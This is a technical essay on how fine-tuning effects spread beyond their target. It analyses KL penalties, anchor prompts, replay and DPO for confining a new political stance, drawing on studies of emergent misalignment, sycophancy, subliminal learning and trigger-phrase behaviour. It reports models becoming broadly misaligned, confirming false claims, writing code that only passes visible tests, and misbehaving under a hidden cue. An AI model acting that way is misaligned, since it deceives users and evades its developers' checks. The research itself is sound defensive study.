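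KL divergence is not symmetrical. KL(reference, model) is large when the trained model rarely gives answers that the reference model used to give. KL(model, reference) is large when the trained model gives answers that the reference model almost never gave, so a stance is penalized more the rarer it was originally. At λ = 1, the right-leaning option would end at about 0.48 if it started at 0.1, but at only 0.18 if it started at 0.001. Kaczér and colleagues don't specify which direction they used, so the formula is only a rough guide to their results.

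In the earlier two-parameter model, neither direction would confine the stance. The stance on the trained issue is g + t, the general leaning plus the issue-specific adjustment, and a penalty on answers about that issue depends only on the sum. For small changes, KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so a penalty of weight 1 gives

L = ½(1 − g − t)² + ½(g + t)².

The penalized loss is smallest at g + t = 0.5. Both parameters still affect the loss equally and move at the same speed, so each ends at 0.25. The intended shift is 0.5 and the spillover is 0.25. An unconstrained run stopped at a shift of 0.5 would have the same spillover, so the penalty has only weakened the training.

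### A test on four kinds of harmful data

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure Python code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples.

They measured the intended learning with 30 held-out questions from the training domain, and spillover with eight general questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. After trying five values of λ, they chose 0.1 because it cut general misalignment by more than 90% and still allowed some in-domain learning.

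| Training data | Misaligned answers in the training domain: ordinary → KL | Misaligned answers to general questions: ordinary → KL |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 51.7% → 35.8% | 19.8% → 1.6% |
| Code | 51.6% → 25.7% | 4.0% → 0.4% |
| Legal | 22.7% → 8.7% | 25.3% → 2.2% |
| Security | 16.8% → 6.6% | 26.3% → 2.0% |

With the KL penalty, general misalignment fell by 90 to 92% on all four datasets. In-domain learning fell by 31% for medical advice, 50% for code and about 61% for legal and security advice. At first sight, the penalty seems to have removed a much larger share of the spillover than of the intended behavior on every dataset.

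The percentages are misleading, though, because the untrained model gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of the general questions. With a baseline this close to zero, even a modest weakening of the shift removes most of the misaligned answers. The probit transform from the previous section corrects for this. If the penalty only moved the model back along a straight probit line toward the untrained model, it would keep the same fraction of both shifts. The next table shows the fractions kept, calculated from the published rates. Kaczér and colleagues did not do this calculation. The last two columns repeat the calculation without incoherent answers.

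| Training data | Intended shift kept | Spillover kept | Intended shift kept, coherent answers only | Spillover kept, coherent answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 86% | 44% | 71% | 42% |
| Code | 64% | 35% | 60% | 32% |
| Security | 51% | 44% | 38% | 41% |

For medical advice, the penalty kept 86% of the intended shift but only 44% of the spillover, so it did confine the training's effect. If it had only weakened the training, about 12% of the general answers would still have been misaligned, far more than the observed 1.6%. For security advice, the penalty mostly weakened the training. Weakening alone would have reduced the rate of misaligned general answers from 26% to about 3%, close to the observed 2%. Legal advice can't go in the table because the untrained model never gave a misaligned legal answer, and the transform needs a rate above zero.

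Ordinary fine-tuning on security advice made 44% of in-domain answers incoherent, compared with 3% under the KL penalty. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so the raw misalignment rates understate how much the ordinary model had learned. Among coherent answers only, the apparent confinement disappears for security but remains for medical advice and code.

These figures come from single runs and are sensitive to the untrained model's tiny rate of misaligned general answers. If that rate were 0.04% instead of 0.08%, the spillover kept would rise from 44% to 48% for both medical and security advice. Kaczér and colleagues also report two results for the legal model at λ = 0.1, with 2.2% and 3.0% of its general answers misaligned, which gives some idea of the noise.

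There is also no curve for unconstrained training at different lengths, which matters because early stopping can work well on its own. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Early stopping eliminated it and kept an average of 93% of task performance. Some of the benefit of a KL penalty might therefore come from preventing the last, least useful part of training. In medical fine-tuning, however, where the training domain was closer to the tested behavior, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

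### Weaker penalties, larger models

The case for confinement is stronger at lower values of λ, where the intended learning stays nearly intact and no conversion is needed. With λ = 0.03, the model trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to 50% of in-domain questions, almost as many as after ordinary training, but its general rate fell from 4.0% to 0.5%. The medical result at this strength, mentioned earlier, was similar but smaller. The penalty worked less well for legal and security advice, where it reduced the general rate by 27% and 47%, respectively, and the in-domain rate by 14% and 10%.

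A larger model did not make the trade-off easier. In Qwen2.5-32B, λ = 0.1 cut general misalignment by 86% to 100%, but it also reduced in-domain learning by 41% for medical advice, 59% for code and about 75% for legal and security advice.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) compared the KL penalty with a more selective penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, using six harmful datasets. The selective method first identifies internal features that cause misaligned answers by strengthening each candidate in the original model and suppressing it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, it penalizes 20 of these features when they move in the harmful direction. Averaged over the six datasets, this cut general misalignment by 93% and in-domain learning by only about 4%. For a comparable drop in misalignment, the KL penalty reduced in-domain learning more.

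Both penalties use the same training text and the same frozen reference model. In the two-parameter model, the KL penalty acts on g + t, while the selective penalty would act mainly on g. However, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained with the selective penalty for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, apparently through features outside the chosen 20.

### Tasks that the penalty blocks

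A company that offers fine-tuning might apply a KL penalty to every customer's job, harmful or not, so Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalty on harmless tasks.

One task was to teach Qwen2.5-7B to simplify arithmetic expressions with redefined operators. In the easiest redefinition, addition and multiplication are swapped, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 30% to 38% exact matches on the three redefined versions. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as without training. On standard arithmetic, the model scored 48% with the penalty, compared with 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

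This failure is more complete than the formula predicts. At λ = 0.1, a correct token that the reference model never chose should reach a probability of about 0.91. Scaling may explain the difference. If a program sums the divergence over all the tokens of an answer but averages the cross-entropy, a nominal λ of 0.1 acts like a much larger one. With an effective λ of 10, the new token would reach only 1/11, or about 0.09, and the model would almost always choose the old one. The published equation doesn't settle how the terms are scaled, so the same λ may have quite different effects in different programs.

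Question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in chatbot training data, gave the opposite result. The model had to copy the phrase that answered a question from a passage. Its score rose from 0% to 42% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 45% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

A small test used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, to train Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty and to 88% with a KL weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, it fell to 61%.

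### Other defenses in the same experiment

A penalty can also compare the models' internal activations instead of their answers. Kaczér and colleagues tested LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. Across a hundredfold range of strengths, the medical model's general misalignment stayed between 20% and 22%, about the same as with no penalty, and its in-domain rate stayed above 51%. Since the penalty didn't reduce the intended learning either, it was probably too weak to matter. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed weights in the thousands for their selective penalty, which also acts on internal activations, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

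Another defense, preventative steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward, so that the weights need not learn what the direction already supplies. At the strongest setting, it reduced general misalignment by about 97% on average, but it also reduced in-domain misalignment, from 52% to 30% for medical advice and from 23% to 4% for legal advice. The two-parameter model would predict roughly this result. If something else supplies g during training, the language model learns less of t, and the new stance disappears when the added direction is removed.

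By the equal-shift standard, mixing in safe examples confined the trait better than the KL penalty did. Kaczér and colleagues added harmless requests with helpful answers from many domains, equal to 5% of the training data. For medical advice, general misalignment fell from 20% to 4%, while the in-domain rate stayed at 52%. An improved version discarded refusals and selected examples that were much more predictable for an aligned model than for misaligned ones. It lowered general misalignment to 1.5% for medical advice and by 94% on average over the four datasets, with in-domain learning intact on all of them. The models still gave many incoherent answers, but those trained with the KL penalty appeared more coherent partly because they had learned less of the task.

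Other experiments with mixed data were less successful. Soligo (2025) reported in a seminar talk that mixing bad medical advice with good advice from other domains did not keep the misalignment narrow. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal and colleagues, similarly found that a KL penalty on separate alignment data worked better than adding that data to the training mix. The choice and amount of data probably explain some of the disagreement. After medical training, Qwen2.5-32B still showed 8% general misalignment when the improved selection made up 5% of the data, and 0.4% when it made up 50%.

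For politics, the content of the mixed examples may matter even more. Graham and colleagues' generic examples left about half of the left-leaning spillover in place. A programming question contains no information about what the model should think of policing, whereas the harmless requests in Kaczér and colleagues' data at least demonstrated the general good behavior they wanted to preserve.

### Which case a reversed stance resembles

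The harmless tasks differ in how much probability the reference model already assigned to conflicting answers. For the redefined arithmetic, it presumably assigned almost all of it to answers that followed the old rules. Training on Faroese question answering mostly added a skill. Training a new political stance could resemble either task, depending on the issue and the question format.

The reference model in Terry's experiment was almost certain of its rating on nearly every political item. Reversing such an opinion would require the trained model to favor a rating the reference model considered very unlikely, and a KL penalty might prevent that altogether. GPT-4.1's free-text answers on economics averaged close to the midpoint of their scale, so moving them rightward may require a smaller change from the original model. But that average could also result from a mix of firm left-leaning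 and firm right-leaning answers.

Most of the words in an answer about taxation are the same whichever side it takes. A few, such as "should" or "should not", express the stance, and the fine-tuned and original models' probabilities would differ most on those. The KL penalty would therefore heavily penalize the intended shift.

A KL penalty on the trained issue would also discourage an unfamiliar tone throughout the answer. Graham and colleagues' rewritten answers suggest that an academic persona causes part of the spillover. If so, a penalty that preserves the model's normal voice could remove that part and leave more of the stance intact, though no one has tested this.

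Even so, the 90% reductions in general misalignment don't reliably predict how much a penalty would reduce political shifts, because they depend on how rare misaligned answers were to begin with. Political scores usually start near the middle of their scale, where halving the strength of the training roughly halves the shift. In Graham and colleagues' right-leaning model, a penalty that halved the strength of the training and had no other effect would leave a shift of about −0.12 on economics and −0.10 on the other subjects.

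## KL penalties on other issues

The KL penalty stops opposing the new stance if the two apply to different questions. In this variant, the model trains freely on taxation, and the penalty covers only anchor prompts, which are questions outside the trained issue, such as questions about abortion or policing. The loss becomes

L(θ) = cross-entropy on the trained issue + λ × (average KL divergence from the reference model on the anchor prompts).

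At each training step, the program draws one batch of taxation questions to compute the cross-entropy and one batch of anchor prompts to compute the divergence. The anchor prompts don't need desired answers because the divergence only compares the two models' token probabilities on some text, which the reference model can generate.

No published test of this method seems to use political anchors. The evidence comes from work on harmful advice, sycophancy and unusual traits, such as a habit of mentioning goblins.

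### What anchors do to the two parameters

In the two-parameter model, the stance on other issues depends only on the general leaning g, so a penalty on anchor prompts acts on g alone:

L = ½(1 − g − t)² + ½λg².

Both terms reach zero at g = 0 and t = 1, where the intended shift is complete and there is no spillover. This holds for any positive λ, whereas a penalty on the trained issue always leaves the shift incomplete.

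Training takes a while to get there, however. The table shows a run with λ = 1 and the same step size as before.

| Steps | Intended shift | Spillover | Spillover without anchors at the same shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The general leaning, g, starts close to zero, where a squared penalty has almost no effect, so at first it grows nearly as fast as it would without anchors. Later the penalty pushes g back down, and t grows to make up the difference. Someone who stopped the experiment after four steps would wrongly conclude that anchors don't work.

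The result also depends on having the parameter t. If g were the only parameter, the loss would be smallest at g = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the intended shift and the spillover would both be 0.5, so the anchors would only weaken the training. A network with billions of weights can almost certainly represent an opinion about taxation alone, but it's less clear how quickly it learns to do so during training.

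### Seven ways to use a few hundred examples

*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, is the most direct test of anchors so far. It compares seven methods using the same set of examples of good behavior, less than a quarter the size of the training data. They chose examples that did not cover every context where the unwanted trait might appear, since a real developer couldn't cover them all either.

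The simplest method mixed the examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight. Another applied a KL penalty on them, and a third penalized changes in the model's internal activations on them. Gradient projection removed the part of each training step that would change the loss on the examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. The last two, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, restricted the directions in which a low-rank adapter could move the weights.

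In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 helpful and harmless examples to try to keep its other answers harmless. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100. Answers below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower, so this test catches much milder changes than Kaczér and colleagues' did.

Mixing in the examples made the model's general answers slightly worse. Giving the examples extra weight protected the general answers, but the model then learned less of the medical behavior. The KL penalty and DPO achieved the best trade-offs, and repeated runs gave similar results. Neither removed the trade-off, although longer training with the KL penalty reduced it, as expected from the two-parameter model. The comparison used whole trade-off curves, so weaker training alone doesn't explain the KL penalty's advantage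 over mixing.

The other experiment, on sycophancy, trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the correct response was always to agree. The model got better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm false claims that it could otherwise have corrected, about mathematics and, less often, about capital cities and medicine.

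In this experiment, the anchors were corrections of false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and the penalty on internal activations both looked promising, but gradient projection gave the best combination of arithmetic and honesty. The error bars were wide, with six runs per method. Across the two experiments, the KL penalty beat most of the more elaborate methods, though DPO roughly matched it in one and gradient projection did better in the other.

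Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) later got much less favorable results in *Inoculation Adapters*. They applied the same kind of penalty to neutral instruction-following examples, usually about 1,000. In each of nine setups, the training data showed both a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment. The KL penalty had the worst average result of the four existing methods they tested, even though they picked the best of three penalty strengths for each setup.

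Riché and colleagues argue that such a penalty limits all generalization, wanted or not. This is a serious drawback when training a model to answer everything in French, because the penalty counteracts the training on every anchor with an English reference answer. The objection matters less here because a new stance on taxation should not appear in answers about policing. It would matter more if the developer also wanted a new tone or format in every answer.

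### Why a written answer constrains less

Suppose the reference model answers a question about abortion with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. The KL divergence on that question is zero only if the fine-tuned model keeps the same split. If the model is instead trained on a written answer of "yes", the loss keeps falling until the probability of "yes" reaches 100%. Mixing in written answers can thus make the opinion they were supposed to protect more extreme, or even reverse it. The same applies at every token of a longer answer.

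A commenter on Azarbal and colleagues' post was nevertheless surprised by the gap between the two methods. If the reference model had written the example answers, the commenter argued, the KL penalty would amount to giving those examples more weight in the mix. The algebra supports this. When the answers y are random samples from the reference model,

average of −log p_θ(y | x) = KL(reference, model) + a constant.

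Training on sampled answers is then a noisy version of the KL penalty. The penalty in the experiment used the KL divergence in the other direction, but the two directions give nearly the same value for small changes.

Azarbal and colleagues replied that their examples came from a separate preference dataset. Mixing in these examples taught the model that dataset's patterns, while the KL penalty on the same text kept the model close to its original probabilities. Some of the "preferred" answers were better than the rejected ones but still flawed, which may be why mixing them in made the model slightly worse. The researchers agreed that repeating the experiment with sampled answers would be valuable.

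Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, have since made a very similar comparison. They taught two models to mention goblins, or to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. During training, each model had the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) "You are a helpful assistant." They wanted the behavior to appear only under that prompt. One version added a KL penalty on the model's answers without any system prompt. Another, called replay, trained on answers that the original model had written, also without a system prompt. Each cell shows how often the behavior appeared under the training prompt, then the average over more than a dozen other prompts.

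| Behavior and model | Ordinary training | KL penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | 56% / 39% | 61% / 5% | 63% / 4% |
| Goblins, Llama-3.1-8B | 60% / 51% | 64% / 6% | 65% / 5% |
| Test-passing code, Qwen3-4B | 69% / 70% | 74% / 11% | 85% / 9% |
| Test-passing code, Llama-3.1-8B | 88% / 87% | 87% / 25% | 87% / 25% |

Replay worked about as well as the KL penalty, so much of the gap in the earlier experiment probably came from who wrote the answers. Kaczér and colleagues also got their best results with mixed data when they selected answers to which an aligned model assigned high probability, which makes the data more like replay.

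With closed models such as GPT-4.1, a developer can upload training examples but can't add a term to the loss. The developer could instead ask the original model hundreds of questions about issues such as abortion and policing, then add its answers to the taxation data. Each question would need several sampled answers, since a single "yes" doesn't show that the model answers "yes" only 70% of the time. Unlike Graham and colleagues' generic examples, this data would contain the opinions the developer wants to preserve.

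The table shows impressive confinement with almost no loss of the trained behavior. But a system prompt is an explicit marker, so the model can easily learn to behave differently when it is present. The line between taxation and welfare spending is much harder for the model to detect.

### How far an anchor's protection reaches

Azarbal and colleagues also built a toy problem to study how far the effect of anchors extends. They taught a small Gemma model to name a color when given a point on a plane and a word. For six categories of words (objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions and negative emotions), the model had to say orange on one side of a line and green on the other. A seventh category, random strings of characters, had its own pair of colors. After training on 12 words from each category, the model was right every time, including on words and points it had not seen.

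The researchers then fine-tuned the model on nine new positive-emotion words with a changed rule. Positive emotions here correspond to the trained issue. The model learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category dropped to zero.

To fix this, they added a few anchors with the original colors. When they used a single anchor word, paired with 20 points, the model usually memorized that word and still failed on other words from the same category. But for random strings, one anchor was enough to recover much of the lost accuracy on other strings.

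Anchoring five words from one category improved the model's accuracy on the rest of that category and, to a lesser extent, on categories without anchors. This happened for objects, foods, actions and animals once there were enough anchor words. Negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one with the new rule, were the hardest to protect. Accuracy on them improved slowly, and anchoring them rarely helped other categories. Similarly, in the sycophancy experiment, only anchors about greatest common divisors, the subject of the training, prevented sycophancy on that subject.

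These anchors were ordinary training examples, with no KL penalty. But the original model put nearly all its probability on one answer for every color, so with that model as the reference, KL(reference, model) would have been almost equal to the cross-entropy on that answer. A KL penalty with a single anchor would probably have led to the same memorization.

### Choosing political anchors

If opinions behave like the toy categories, the issues most similar to taxation, such as welfare spending or trade unions, will need the most anchors, and anchors on distant subjects will help them little. One way to find the vulnerable issues is to fine-tune the model once without anchors and measure which opinions shift. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning model shifted strongly on criminal justice and less on food, so a few hundred anchors would be better used on policing and sentencing than on recipes.

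Each issue also needs many phrasings. Kamal and colleagues found that rewording the prompt could change a model's economic score even without any training. With only one anchor for an issue, a model may memorize the answer, as the toy model memorized its word. It could then keep its exact answer to "Should abortion be legal?" while its opinion of abortion clinics shifts to the right. No experiment has shown how many phrasings are enough for political opinions, but a developer can at least hold out some phrasings and question formats and check that the model's stance on those hasn't changed either.

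Anchors on abortion protect the model's views on guns only insofar as the same part of the model is responsible for both. A third parameter makes this concrete. Let h be an attitude toward government regulation that affects taxation and guns but not abortion:

stance on taxation = g + h + t

stance on guns = g + h

stance on abortion = g

Without anchors, all three parameters grow equally and end at ⅓, so the spillover is 0.67 on guns and 0.33 on abortion. With anchors on abortion, g returns to zero, and h and t each end at ½. The spillover on abortion disappears, but the spillover on guns only falls to 0.5.

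Spillover onto an issue that depended on h alone, perhaps environmental rules, would rise from 0.33 to 0.5, because h now produces some of the effect that g did. We don't know whether real models contain anything like h, though Tam's steering results suggest that partisanship has more than one dimension. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also saw misalignment return through other features after they penalized the main ones.

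Success should therefore be measured on issues without anchors. A fairer test would put anchors on half of the other issues, measure spillover on the rest, then swap the halves and repeat.

### Issues that should move with the trained one

Training a model to take a new stance on one issue can reasonably change some of its opinions on others. Suppose the reference model favors high taxes, generous public services and small deficits, and a developer trains it to favor much lower taxes. If KL penalties hold the other two opinions fixed, the model's positions are inconsistent unless it also claims that tax cuts pay for themselves. A person who changed their mind about taxes would normally accept less spending or more borrowing.

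A KL penalty on other issues could also weaken the intended shift. Arguments for lower taxes often include claims about wasteful spending, and penalizing changes in the model's answers about spending makes the model less likely to use those arguments.

A developer could leave spending and deficits without anchors and separately report how much the model's opinions on them change, without counting this as spillover. Or it could instead decide what the model should think about them and include those answers in the training data, which makes both topics part of the trained issue.

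Deciding which issues belong in this group is harder. Voters who want lower taxes also tend to oppose gun control, but many people hold one view without the other. A reasonable test is whether someone could adopt the new stance on taxation and keep their old view on the other issue without contradicting themselves. Abortion passes this test easily, so it should have anchors. Gun control passes for most people, but a committed libertarian may see taxation and gun control as one question about the limits of government, so the test depends partly on political philosophy.

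### Contexts without anchors

A model can pass every ordinary test and still show an unwanted trait when a question resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with several common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless data into the training set and training on it afterward.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the system prompt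 asked for the answer in the form of a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with code, so the model was still broadly misaligned, but mainly when the prompt contained a cue from the training data.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, but an experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that anchors can have the same effect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a fixed phrase in the system prompt, such as "The session number is 849172." The KL penalty applied only to answers without a system prompt. After training, they asked the model general questions unrelated to finance.

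Under other system prompts or none, the penalty cut misaligned answers from 49% to 3%. With the phrase present, 57% of answers were misaligned after ordinary training and 69% after training with the penalty. Zhao and colleagues considered this a success because they wanted the phrase to act as a trigger. But the model had learned to limit its bad behavior to prompts with the phrase rather than to finance, and when the phrase was present, the behavior still spread to every subject.

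Something similar could happen with a political stance learned from academic prose like Graham and colleagues' economics answers. If all the anchors on policing are short, casual questions, the model may keep its old views in casual conversation but become right-leaning on policing when someone asks in the style of an economics seminar or after a series of questions about taxes. Adding anchors in those styles should help, and so should testing the model in them. But no list of contexts will be complete, and a developer who didn't write the training data may not know which cues matter.

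### Hidden preferences in the training answers

Another model often writes the training answers, and its preferences can pass to the model trained on them even when the text doesn't mention those preferences. This effect is called subliminal learning. In the standard demonstration, a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls too. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same weights. So if a developer uses a partisan system prompt to make a model write right-leaning answers about taxation, then trains the same model on those answers, the training might also pass on opinions about other issues that readers couldn't find in the text.

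Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty against subliminal learning in five models. They applied it to the training text and used no anchors. The penalty had full strength during the first of three passes through the data, then faded to zero. With number sequences as training data, it reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With solutions to math problems, it reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students' math scores improved by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty.

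The timing of the penalty made a large difference in another test, in which a small Qwen model learned math from solutions written in French. The researchers wanted it to keep answering English questions in English. Before training, the model solved 29% of the math problems, and a language detector classed 5.5% of its answers as French.

| KL penalty | Answers in French, averaged over training | Math problems solved |
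|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 59% |
| Constant | 4% | 38% |
| First pass only | 7% | 56% |
| Full in the first pass, then fading | 5.5% | 52% |
| Last pass only | 39% | 42% |

The French figure for the last row includes two passes without any penalty, so it overstates the failure of late regularization. The loss in mathematics is harder to dismiss. Fading out an early penalty makes sense when it covers the training text, because it also slows the intended learning there. Penalties on other issues don't oppose the intended shift in the same way, so there is less reason to remove them.

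These results cover animal preferences and one stylistic habit. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment but couldn't do so reliably, so they couldn't test whether it could be prevented.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used a method closer to anchor prompts. They measured the trait by combining the model's probabilities on a fixed set of questions and answers into a single score, and penalized the model only when this score left a narrow range around its starting value. In one test, number sequences from a malicious teacher led the student to give malicious answers 29.6% of the time. The penalty reduced that to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

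A political version could score the model's left-right position on each of the other issues and give each issue its own allowed range. The range could be narrow for abortion and wider for public spending, where some movement is consistent with a new view of taxes. Unlike a KL penalty, this would let the model change its wording, but it would miss any change the score doesn't measure, such as the model becoming more libertarian without moving left or right.

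## Preference and reinforcement training with a reference model

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers, has no KL penalty unless a developer adds one. Reinforcement learning usually includes one from the start. Preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, usually does too, though the penalty is less visible. Companies use these last two methods to turn raw language models into chatbots, and either could teach a model a new stance on taxation.

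### Reward minus distance

The standard objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) take as their starting point in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(model, reference).

The average runs over the training prompts and the model's answers to them. The reward is a number for each answer, often from a second model that predicts human ratings. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the slope of the probit line.

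For each prompt, the best possible answer probabilities are

p(answer) = p0(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where p0 is the reference model's probability and Z is whatever number makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a question about taxation has only two answers, an old stance and a new one. The reference model gives the new stance 10% of the time, and the reward for the new stance is 1 higher than for the old one. With β = 0.5, the new stance has a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the old stance, so its probability becomes 0.74/1.64, or 45%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier rises from e² to e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability of the new stance is above 99.9%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a stance that the reference model almost never gives.

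| β | New stance, starting from 10% | New stance, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 13% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The result is very sensitive to β. This fits the mathematics run of Kaczér and colleagues, where the model went from learning almost fully to not learning at all when the KL weight was increased tenfold. Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so a β of 0.1 could be a strong or a negligible penalty, depending on the scale of the rewards.

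The reward and the penalty apply only to prompts that appear in training. If every prompt is about taxation, neither measures the model's opinions on policing. The same is true of the supervised KL penalty on the trained issue.

A developer could add anchor prompts on other issues and give every answer to them the same reward. The reward then cancels out of the formula, so the optimal answer probabilities on those prompts match the reference model's. But this is the anchoring method again, which ordinary reinforcement learning on one issue doesn't include.

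### The same trade-off in pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same solution without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rearranging the formula above gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

reward(answer) = β log[p(answer)/p0(answer)] + a term shared by all answers to the prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about ratings. It puts the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The shared term cancels in the difference, which leaves a loss for each pair:

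−log σ(β log[p(preferred)/p0(preferred)] − β log[p(rejected)/p0(rejected)]).

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to raters who prefer the new stance 73% of the time, since σ(1) = 0.73. With that mix of preferences and β = 0.5, DPO should also stop at 45%. But someone who wants a right-leaning model will normally mark the right-leaning answer as better in every pair. No finite reward gap makes a preference 100% certain, so even with the pull toward the reference model still in the formula, the loss keeps falling as the new stance approaches 100%, whatever the value of β. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes the result as ignoring the KL term and overfitting the data.

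*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) presents IPO, a variant of DPO, as a remedy for DPO's weak regularization. IPO trains the model toward a fixed change, equal to 1/(2β), in the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, even when the preference data always favor one side. In the two-answer example, the new stance's probability would stop at 94% for β = 0.1 and at 23% for β = 0.5.

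Giving training a definite end point on the preference pairs doesn't protect the model's performance on other tasks. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on preferences about helpful and harmless chat, then tested them on common sense and mathematics. Scores fell significantly after both DPO and IPO, but not after a method with a separate reference penalty.

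Pairs may help with confinement in a different way. If both answers have the same length and tone, their shared style mostly cancels out of the loss, and training acts on what differs between them. Pairing a right-leaning academic answer with a left-leaning one might therefore remove the spillover that seemed to come from style in the experiment by Graham and colleagues, though nobody seems to have tested this. The remaining difference is still political, and the model can learn it as a general leaning.

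### Political training with answer pairs

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) made an early political use of DPO in *PoliTune*. They collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from Reddit, and used Llama3-70B to filter them. The same model then wrote an instruction for each post, an answer from the desired side and an answer from the opposite side. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer about checking sources relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, while the rejected one relies on the *New York Times* and the BBC.

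This gave 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs, which Agiza and colleagues used to train low-rank adapters for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with β = 0.1. Both models moved in the intended direction on five questions about parties, politicians and ideology, and Llama3-8B also did so on the Political Compass Test. DPO's pull toward the reference model therefore doesn't prevent a shift in political stance. The experiment can't show whether the pull would confine a shift to the intended issues, because the training data covered a whole ideology and left no issues on which the stance was supposed to stay the same.

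In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) measured spillover much more directly. They sampled eight answers to each of 500 Pew survey questions from the model they were about to train. Simulated users then picked the best and worst of the eight, according to how popular each answer was in their party. One copy of the model learned from a group of users that was 90% Democrats, and the other from a group that was 90% Republicans. Both were trained using DPO with β = 0.1 and low-rank adapters.

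On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the Democratic copy's answers were on average more popular with Democrats. Drift common to both copies doesn't affect this gap in popularity, because the copies were trained toward opposite sides.

The researchers then withheld one of four broad domains, such as foreign policy or economic policy and welfare, from training and tested the models on that domain alone. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt format. Their directional gap was about two-thirds as large as after training on all four domains in one format, and more than four-fifths as large in the other. Transfer was less consistent in the other models. Mistral showed a stable political direction mainly on economic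 policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's changes varied with the domain and the prompt.

Setting β = 0.1 did not confine the change in Qwen. The proportions are similar to those for GPT-4.1 after ordinary fine-tuning on economics, but the measures differ, and training on three domains should produce more spillover than training on one. The domain tests were also small, with 8 to 48 usable questions each.

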